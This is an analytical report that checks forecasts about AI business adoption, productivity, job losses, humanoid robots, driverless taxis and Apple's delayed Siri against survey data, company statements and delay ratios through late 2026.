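The official U.S. measure of business AI use is a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. From 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use varies a lot by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported rates of 39.7% in the information sector in May and about 14% in retail.

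Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with separate surveys of workers and executives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a global survey in which the consulting firm McKinsey asks people about their employers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds data from the payments company Ramp.

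| Source | Who is in it | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% (autumn 2026) |
| Worker survey | US workers | Generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025) |
| Ramp | US firms on its platform | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Executive survey | US firms, weighted by staff | The firm uses AI | 78% (November 2025) |
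| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |

Part of the spread in survey results comes from whether firms are weighted equally or by number of employees. If 99 firms have ten employees each and one has 990, and the big firm and 18 of the small ones use AI, then 19% of firms use it, but 59% of employees work at a firm that does. Allen thinks the results probably differ mainly because the surveys cover different groups and count them differently.

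However, weighting seems to explain less than that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the Census figure for late 2025 and early 2026 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. The executive survey, also weighted by employment, found 78% at about the same time. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%, and most of the rest must come from the sample of firms, the question or the person answering it. An executive may count a few chatbot subscriptions that a Census respondent would consider too minor to mention.

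Changing the wording of a survey question can affect measured AI adoption as much as a year of real growth. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked about "any business function" instead, the figure jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) doubts that this will confuse firms, since the new question mentions the old name. Any comparison of the two series still needs to be checked for effects of the change.

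Gartner's 80% forecast probably came true on its loosest reading, since "enterprises" usually means larger organisations and a single use of a generative model was enough to count. McKinsey's figure of nearly 90% fits that reading best, although it covers all kinds of AI. Gartner's forecast was far too high for firms in general. Even among American firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's six-survey average of the Census figure was only 40.7% in October 2026.

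A newer Gartner forecast is still unresolved. According to Salesforce, Gartner expects 40% of enterprise applications to include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. Software companies could fulfill the forecast by adding agents to their products, even if no customers use them.

### From trying AI to depending on it

In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. Of those organisations, 44% had moved past experiments and pilots and were scaling it. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, the same as a year earlier, and 6% said that it accounted for at least 5% of profit and that its value was significant.

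Workers' habits look similar. In the survey Allen describes, 41% of American workers had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

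Surveys can support both the forecast that nearly every large company would use AI by 2026 and the forecast that AI would matter to very few of them.

### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

The most quoted statistic about disappointing AI projects came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its July 2025 report, *The GenAI Divide*, by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI. Press coverage often turned this into a claim that 95% of pilots fail, which the report's own numbers contradict:

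| Type of tool | Organisations that investigated it | Ran a pilot | Successfully implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% figure comes from the second row and includes the 80% of organisations that never piloted a task-specific tool. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20). Of the 50% that piloted chatbots, four-fifths succeeded (40 ÷ 50).

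The definition of success was also demanding. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. The 95% therefore included companies that had saved some money but not measured it and companies whose pilots were still running, as well as those whose projects had failed.

The sample can't support a precise figure either. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations, it represents about three successes, which even in a random sample would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 16%. The sample was not random, and the researchers described the figures as only directionally accurate. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report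 recommended systems of that kind to companies.

The report was right that most companies had seen little return on their spending. McKinsey's larger survey also found that 63% did not report any effect on profit. But that is well below 95%, and results from the first half of 2025 are weak evidence of whether the same companies would succeed later with better tools.

### Klarna hires people again

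The Swedish payments company Klarna was one of the most vocal advocates of replacing staff with AI. In February 2024, it said that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

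Klarna kept the assistant, though, and by that autumn said it was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna had overestimated how much of the agents' job was routine. A chatbot can answer most routine questions and still be a poor substitute for the people who handle the difficult ones.

### Data centres and GDP

AI has affected the economy more clearly through what companies spend on it than through what it does for them. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that without investment in data centres and information-processing technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, October 2025).

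That makes the economy sound almost entirely dependent on AI, but much of the equipment comes from abroad:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company imports $1 billion of chips, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and GDP does not change. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the 2025 boom contributed less to growth once they subtracted imported equipment.

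*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) gives a more complete estimate. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP (1.3 × 0.25). He got about the same result from the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which allows for effects such as higher interest rates discouraging other investment. Adding the stock-market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, raised the estimate to 0.6%.

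Furman stresses that this is one model, and that the true share of imports might be higher, which would make the effect smaller. The estimate also covers only spending, so a data centre would add as much to GDP during construction even if nobody ever used it.

### Is AI raising productivity yet?

To find out whether AI makes work more productive, economists look at output per hour, which can rise without any improvement in technology:

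growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital share × growth in capital per hour)

Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra labour and equipment. If capital receives 40% of income and firms give each worker 3% more equipment, output per hour should rise by about 1.2% even if production methods don't improve.

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a version of total factor productivity that also removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%, but this adjusted measure grew by only 0.07%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, reached a similar conclusion for 2024 and 2025 and calculated that total factor productivity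 had fallen in 2026, according to 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese report from July 2026.

In the same report, Furman was more positive and thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in total, so on his estimate AI would account for only about a thirtieth of the gain. By November he called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects and attributed most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. None of these economists thinks the effect so far is large, though they disagree about whether it is small or zero.

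These numbers count against Sam Altman's suggestion that agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. That forecast can't be checked until about the start of 2029.

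The effect could be larger later. Furman describes a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises. Some firms are paying people to work out how to use AI but have not yet produced anything to sell from that work, most are not using AI at scale, and perhaps a tenth have already made substantial gains. He expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

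### Expected job cuts and Amodei's warning

Companies have overestimated how soon AI would change the size of their workforce. In mid-2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's staff within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. Similarly, 13% had expected AI to increase staff, and 8% reported that it had. The result was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in the sample does not explain it. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%.

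Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The forecast is open until May 2030, and he said "could," which makes it a warning rather than a firm prediction.

Nothing on that scale has happened so far. Furman says the American economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment before the AI boom added to demand. According to Tabarrok, 2.0% of firms in the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26 said AI had reduced their total employment in the past six months, and 2.3% said it had increased it. Mihov said an executive at a company that had blamed layoffs on AI told him the company had simply hired too many people during and after the pandemic.

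Total employment is a poor test of a forecast about entry-level jobs. A firm that hires two graduates a year instead of ten, and keeps more of its experienced staff, can report no change in total employment. Carollo and colleagues found evidence of some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and they think most of the adjustment is still to come. CFR, an American think tank, goes further and argues that the only open question is how much AI will hurt the labour market. Amodei's forecast would require a far larger change than anyone has measured, but less than a third of the five years he allowed has passed.

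### Why firms adopt AI slowly

A company usually has to connect an AI system to its own records before the system is much use. Customer details, contracts and accounts often sit in separate programs, each with its own access rules. An agent that can change those records also needs restricted permissions and a log of its actions. Setting all this up delays adoption, as do the approvals and trial runs that Chen and Stratton described at software firms.

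Liability can reduce the time AI saves, and better models do not automatically fix this. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to process an insurance claim. If AI drafts the decision, a person checks it in five minutes, and one claim in ten has to be redone by hand, the average falls to seven minutes (5 + 0.1 × 20). But if the insurer's lawyers insist on an 18-minute check because the company is responsible for any mistake, the average is 20 minutes and the AI saves no time. Even a model that made no mistakes would save only two minutes per claim until the lawyers agreed to a shorter check.

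The way people organise their work may also limit AI's effect on profit. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, about twice as many as saw any effect on profit. An hour that an employee saves adds to profit only if the company sells more or pays for fewer hours. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned how work was done because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. That doesn't prove redesign was the cause of their success, since well-run companies may be better at both, but it fits what happened at the software firms, where extra code piled up waiting for review.

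One in five respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of running costs. The price per unit of AI use has fallen, but agents that write software or reason through long problems use so many more units that total costs can still rise.

Firms have become better at forecasting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government study that TechInformed describes. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

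## Humanoid robots and driverless taxis

AI software can reach millions of people within days of its release, though firms may be slow to adopt it. A robot maker has to build every machine, and a driverless car that makes a mistake can kill someone. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the boldest forecasts about both humanoid robots and driverless taxis. The first rides or robots off the production line often came within about a year of the promised date, but the promised numbers were much further off.

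### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla wants to use Optimus, its humanoid robot, first for factory work. In June 2024 the company said that two of them were performing tasks in a factory on their own, and Musk told shareholders he expected one or two thousand to be working in its factories by 2025. In January 2025 he said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 that year, and that he was "confident" several thousand would be doing useful things by the end of the year. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) collects these statements.

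Musk also expected output to grow fivefold every year after that (Fortune, 2025), which would mean about 50,000 robots in 2026. Wccftech quoted him as saying that customers would get their first robots in the second half of 2026.

On Tesla's January 2026 earnings call, Musk said Optimus was "still in the R&D phase" and that the company was not using it in its factories "in a material way". He did not answer when asked how many of the robots Tesla had. Electrek found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds in 2025.

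This is one of the clearest misses of the period. Musk forecast what his own company would build and use in its factories within eleven months, so he could not blame customers or regulators for the miss.

On its latest call, on 21 October 2026, Tesla reported progress and another delay. It had started early production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. Musk said the line would need at least a year to reach that rate, and he expected to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla disclosed no figures for output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

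| Date of statement | Claim about Optimus | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 working in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built | End of 2025 | Missed, probably by a factor of ten or more |
| January 2025 | Several thousand doing useful things | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Fivefold growth, or about 50,000 built | End of 2026 | Open, but almost certain to miss |
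| January 2025 | First deliveries to customers | End of 2026 | Open, but Tesla now expects late 2027 |
| January 2026 | Start of production | End of 2026 | Met by October |

If deliveries begin at the end of 2027, the delay ratio will be about 1.5. That is no worse than for many software forecasts, but it covers only the first delivery. In July 2025 Musk said he would be "shocked" if Tesla were not making 100,000 robots a month within 60 months, according to Teslarati. That forecast is open until July 2030, and the Fremont line could not meet it alone, because its million robots a year would be about 83,000 a month. Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas, where it eventually wants to make ten million robots a year (胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*).

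### Figure and 1X

Two younger companies promised robots for the home. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, the head of the American company Figure, said the company would begin early "alpha" tests in homes that year, two years sooner than he had planned. In October Figure unveiled a model designed for homes, but it was not selling the robot to households at the end of the year. The forecast is hard to grade from outside because a private test in a few homes would have met it.

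In March 2025 Bernt Børnich, chief executive of the Norwegian-American company 1X, said the company would test its robot Neo in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. In October 1X opened orders at $20,000, with deliveries to start in 2026, so it appears to have missed the 2025 target. It also planned to have remote workers operate the robot for chores it had not learned, which makes a home delivery weak evidence of what the robot can do by itself.

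Figure reported that its robots worked about 1,250 hours over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The work was useful, but one person working forty hours a week would log the same hours in about 31 weeks.

### What "unsupervised" means

A driverless taxi is unsupervised when nobody in the car is ready to take over, so a taxi with an employee watching from the passenger seat is supervised, even if the employee never has to intervene.

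When an unsupervised car stops because it can't work out how to pass some roadworks, for example, a person elsewhere can look through its cameras and advise it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recorded 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per 100 rides, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If each stop took two minutes and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, people were helping for about a quarter of one per cent of the driving time, which is very different from driving the cars by remote control.

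### Tesla's robotaxis

In January 2025 Musk said that Teslas would carry paying passengers in Austin, Texas, that June with nobody else in the car. He also expected the service to spread across much of the United States within the year, according to Fortune. Tesla opened the service on 22 June, but with an employee in each car. After 31 days, its roughly a dozen cars had driven 7,000 miles (Fortune, 2025).

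On the July call, Musk raised his forecast, saying the service would probably be available to half of the American population by the end of 2025. Value the Markets' *Tesla profit plunges in latest quarter* reported that he described this as a goal and said it depended on regulators. In October he lowered the forecast to eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year, and said Tesla would remove the monitors in large parts of Austin by then.

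| Musk's forecast in 2025 | Deadline | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: nobody in the cars in Austin | June 2025 | First rides without monitors in January 2026 | 2.4 |
| July: service for half the US population (a goal) | End of 2025 | About 4.2 million people in November 2026 | At least 3.1 |
| July: hundreds of thousands of cabs | End of 2026 | About 1,300 in early December 2026 | Open |
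| October: no monitors in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | First rides in January 2026, apparently the whole fleet by August | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| October: eight to ten metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Two at the deadline, eight in November 2026 | 5.5 |

The date Tesla removed the monitors depends on how many cars have to be without one. Tesla removed them from a few cars in January 2026, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only in August that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. Texas did not require monitors, so regulation cannot explain this delay.

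At the end of 2025, Tesla was operating robotaxis only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It planned to expand to seven more cities, according to Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings*. In early November 2026, Fort Worth became the seventh city with service without safety monitors, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026)). San Antonio followed a week later.

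界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) shows that Tesla's own count had already reached eight when it added Fort Worth, because the count includes California. Tesla's cars in California have had a person at the wheel, and Dallas and Fort Worth are one metropolitan area. The forecast of eight to ten areas therefore came true in November 2026 only if the Bay Area counts. It should count, because Musk had said that new cities would start with safety drivers.

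Musk's forecast that Tesla's robotaxis would cover half the US population was much further off. DoNews' *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026), a machine-written brief, puts the population covered after the San Antonio launch at about 4.2 million. Even if the true figure is twice that, it is only about 5 per cent of the roughly 170 million Musk forecast.

Tesla's unsupervised mileage nevertheless grew very fast in 2026. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised by late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The total was nearly two million by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether this includes miles with a monitor.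 The figure could be for unsupervised miles alone, since growing from two million to ten million in nine weeks takes about 20% a week, and Tesla had reported double-digit weekly growth.

That pace will not produce the hundreds of thousands of cabs forecast for the end of 2026. Kothari gives a fleet of just over 1,300, which is less than 1% of even 200,000. Musk has kept making new forecasts, as he has with AGI dates. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a satirical site that logs them, lists one from April 2026 that unsupervised driving would be in "a dozen or so" states by the end of the year. As of November, Tesla had unsupervised driving in two states.

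### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, was Waymo's closest American rival. In July 2023 Kyle Vogt, who ran the company, told investors that a large city could absorb several thousand of Cruise's cars. The next month California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. In September Vogt said that federal approval to mass-produce the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel, was "just days away".

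On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as it was designed to do after one, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Two days later Cruise halted driverless service everywhere.

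The approval never came, and General Motors gave up on the Origin in July 2024. That December it stopped funding the taxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it. Vogt's forecast that approval would come within a few days has no delay ratio because the approval will now never happen.

### Waymo

Waymo's own forecasts were more accurate. In May 2023 it was giving about 10,000 rides a week and expected to give ten times as many by the summer of 2024. It reached 100,000 a week that August. Its yearly total more than tripled to 15 million rides in 2025, and by February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

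Waymo's plan for 2026 looks too ambitious. In February the company said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. It was operating in 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*), and Hong counts 15 American cities at the end of October. Waymo had therefore added about nine in nine months. It could still claim success if "expand into" includes testing, but if the phrase means carrying passengers, Waymo would have to more than double the year's additions in the last two months.

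Growth has also slowed in California. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there, a record but only 50% more than a year earlier and 8% more than in April. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. Waymo still has until the end of 2026 to reach its target of a million rides a week nationally, but almost two-thirds of them would have to come from outside California.

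Forecasts for Waymo since 2023 have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Anyone who concluded from the Cruise accident that driverless taxis had no near-term future was much too pessimistic, because Waymo's rides grew more than tenfold afterward. But General Motors' concern about money had some basis. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, and Waymo probably accounts for much of that loss.

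### How many miles show that a car is safe?

A driverless fleet has to drive a very long way before anyone can show that it is safer than people, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose that people have one every *m* miles on average. A fleet exactly as safe as people would then have this chance of driving *n* miles without one:

chance of no serious crash = *e*^(−*n*/*m*)

To be reasonably sure that a clean record isn't luck, that chance should be below 5%, so:

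*n* = *m* × ln(20) ≈ 3*m*

If human drivers cause a serious injury once every five million miles, a driverless fleet must drive about 15 million miles without one to provide strong evidence that it is at least as safe. Americans have a fatal crash roughly once every 85 million miles, so similar evidence on fatal crashes would take about 250 million miles without one. If the fleet had one fatal crash, the requirement would rise to about 400 million miles.

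Given these numbers, a company can't safely go from a dozen cars to half the country within months. At the pace of its first 31 days, Tesla would have needed about 180 years to drive 15 million miles. A million miles without a serious crash would also have been weak evidence of safety, because a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 67% chance of driving that far without one.

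Waymo has driven enough miles to support much stronger conclusions. It passed 300 million autonomous miles in October 2026 (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026) and has been adding about 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). That is plenty for comparing injuries but still marginal for comparing deaths.

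The formula also assumes that roads, weather and software stay the same. If a company changes its software or moves to a snowy city, some of the old miles no longer count as evidence. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, after it had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

### Why physical systems miss dates differently

When OpenAI finally released GPT-5, hundreds of millions of people could use it almost at once. Companies deploy robots and driverless taxis a few at a time, so they can launch the first one fairly close to the predicted date and still be years late with the thousandth. A forecast should give separate dates for the first and the thousandth.

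Humanoid robots have fallen short of forecasts partly because they lack training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable store of recordings of what hands feel and do. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots. In January 2025 Musk expected to build about 10,000 robots within the year and have several thousand of them doing useful things. To train Optimus, Tesla now plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy.

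The hands are the hardest part of the robot to build. Lambert reports that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but able to survive constant wear, and that Tesla's engineers still have doubts about the custom gears. Worn fingertips have to be replaced. Musk said one of the remaining tasks was to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month.

Manufacturing adds delays that software does not have. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how many robots Tesla can finish. If each part had a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty, only 37% of robots would have no faulty parts. Factories find and fix such problems by building more units, so output usually starts slowly even when the design is good.

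Driverless cars also need permission from regulators. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's taxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. Waymo could not begin expanding across 18 California counties until a state regulator approved its plan in August 2026. Tesla's newest taxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals, and the federal road-safety regulator sent the company 21 requests about how it certified that the car meets safety standards. Permit requirements explain part of Tesla's shortfall in cities, but they don't explain the monitors in Austin or the shortfall in robots.

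### Rodney Brooks and the case for humanoids

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks humanoids will not be productive any time soon. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies are wrong to expect robots to learn skilled handwork from videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that detect light pressure, and a video records none of their signals. Speech and image recognition advanced, he wrote, because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures well, but they have no equivalent for touch.

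Brooks also thinks full-size walking robots are unsafe near people. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has about eight times the mass, and it needs a lot of energy to keep its balance. If it falls, that energy can injure anyone nearby. In January 2026, he predicted that the hands of humanoids in real use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

The best evidence against Brooks from 2026 is a demonstration that Figure published that same month. Its robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-size kitchen in about four minutes, with no human control. In other tests it picked single pills out of a box and pushed a set amount of liquid from a syringe. The robot had touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, which supports Brooks's claim that touch matters, but its performance casts doubt on his view that progress will take so long. However, Figure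 chose which runs to show, and a successful four-minute run doesn't show how often the robot fails.

The Chinese company Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, which shows that a factory could build the several thousand Musk had targeted. However, most of Unitree's buyers wanted them for research, teaching or shows, not to replace a worker. Lambert considers the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics at least as far along as Tesla, but says they are struggling with the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

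So far Brooks has been more accurate than Musk about useful work by humanoid robots. Brooks's forecast for 2036 is much riskier because it requires robot hands to stay far behind human hands for another ten years, while several companies will probably have thousands of robots practising every day. A good early test would be how many hours of work customers pay for with no remote operator, and how many of those hours a person must spend correcting mistakes. No humanoid maker has published both figures.

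## AI products that were announced and then delayed or withdrawn

A company that announces a release date is forecasting its own work. Its managers know how the product performs in tests, how many engineers are working on it and which faults remain. Outsiders guessing when OpenAI would release GPT-5 knew none of this, so one might expect companies' own dates to be much more accurate.

But the announcement itself can also help a company by reassuring investors that it has not fallen behind and persuading customers to wait instead of buying from a rival. A public date gives staff a deadline. The company gets these benefits immediately, but the harm from missing the date comes months later, so it has reason to announce a date that it has, say, a 60% chance of meeting, and to present it as settled.

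### Apple's personalised Siri

On 10 June 2024, Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. Apple said its voice assistant, Siri, would be able to search a user's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks across apps. For example, if a user asked when their mother's flight was landing, Siri would find the flight and check it against live tracking. Apple said it would release the first features that autumn in a public test version, and some others "over the course of the next year", which set a deadline of 10 June 2025.

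Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told Ulanoff (2025), in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, that the company had been highly confident it would finish by December 2024 or, if not, by the following spring.

Apple advertised a new version of Siri when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of someone from a meeting months earlier. On 7 March 2025, Apple said the new features were taking longer than it had thought and would arrive "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025). Apple then withdrew the commercial. It had been part of a campaign that lasted several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

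Apple attributed the delay to Siri's unreliability. In *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (Stern, 2025), Federighi said the first version could do what Apple had shown but failed when requests went "off the beaten path". *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report of an internal meeting at which a Siri manager said the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

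Siri's success rate can be as low as 80% even when every part of the system works well, because small errors add up, as they do for other agents. To answer the question about the flight, Siri has to identify the user's mother, find the right message, read the flight number and look up the arrival time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 81% of the time.

Critics doubted that Apple had ever had a working product. In *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (2025), John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that Apple's staff had shown reporters many Apple Intelligence features live in June 2024, but none of the new Siri features. He called the Siri footage a concept video. Federighi and Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, later told Stern that they had filmed real software. Both accounts could be largely true, because software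 that fails on one request in three can still be filmed when it works.

Apple kept most of its promises from that day, but it missed its forecast for the most ambitious part, which was also the most useful for advertising. Joswiak counted more than 20 features that Apple had delivered, and Federighi said that about half of the eight minutes on Siri had covered things that shipped.

### The lawsuits, and what a missed date cost

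Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action over the Siri advertising in March 2025, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The plaintiffs said Apple had promoted abilities that "did not exist at the time", Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple agrees to $250 mln settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026) reported. An American advertising watchdog had concluded that Apple wrongly suggested the new Siri was already available.

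On 5 May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million, with payments of $25 to $95 per device, to settle claims that it had falsely advertised AI features for Siri (Bloomberg Law's *Apple Agrees to $250 Million Deal Ending AI Feature False Ad Row* (2026)). The agreement still needed a judge's approval, and The Next Web noted that it did not end all the litigation over Siri. Shareholders had brought a separate case in June 2025.

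The settlement was only about 0.6% of the sales involved. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) gives a figure of 37 million devices at an average price of about $1,110, or $41 billion. If Apple makes a 40% profit on each extra phone, the advertising would have covered the settlement by raising sales by about 1.5%. This leaves out lawyers' fees and the damage to Apple's reputation, which Gruber thought was the greater loss. Still, the threat of such a payment gives a company little reason to be cautious about release dates.

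### What Apple had released by late 2026

Apple announced the replacement, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. This time developers could test it the same day, and Apple (2026) promised a beta for the public later in the year. Apple released it on 14 September.

The new Siri took 27 months from its 2024 announcement instead of 12, a delay ratio of 2.3. The ratio is about 4 when measured against Apple's private expectation of December 2024. The March 2025 forecast is harder to grade. Apple missed it by about six months if "in the coming year" meant within twelve months, but Apple later said it had meant 2026, a date it met. The 2026 forecast came true in about half the time it allowed.

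The release counts even though Siri AI is still in beta, because Apple had promised only a beta in 2024. Apple had also promised to start with US English, so adding other languages later, from 26 October 2026, doesn't change the grade. Apple left iPhones and iPads in the European Union out of the release, and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). It was also still working through regulatory requirements in China.

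The Siri abilities Apple showed in 2024 now mostly work. A reviewer for Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from the June 2026 launch with his own data, and nearly all of his tests succeeded. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, describes Siri finding her holiday dates in an email and then a friend's message about the airport transfer. But Siri sometimes gave no response to a question, often enough for her to call it a trend.

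*Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) collects conflicting reviews of Siri AI. David Pogue called it a life changer, while Federico Viticci thought its models were worse than competitors' for anything beyond simple questions. Viticci found it most useful for taking actions in Apple's apps, which other companies' assistants have less access to.

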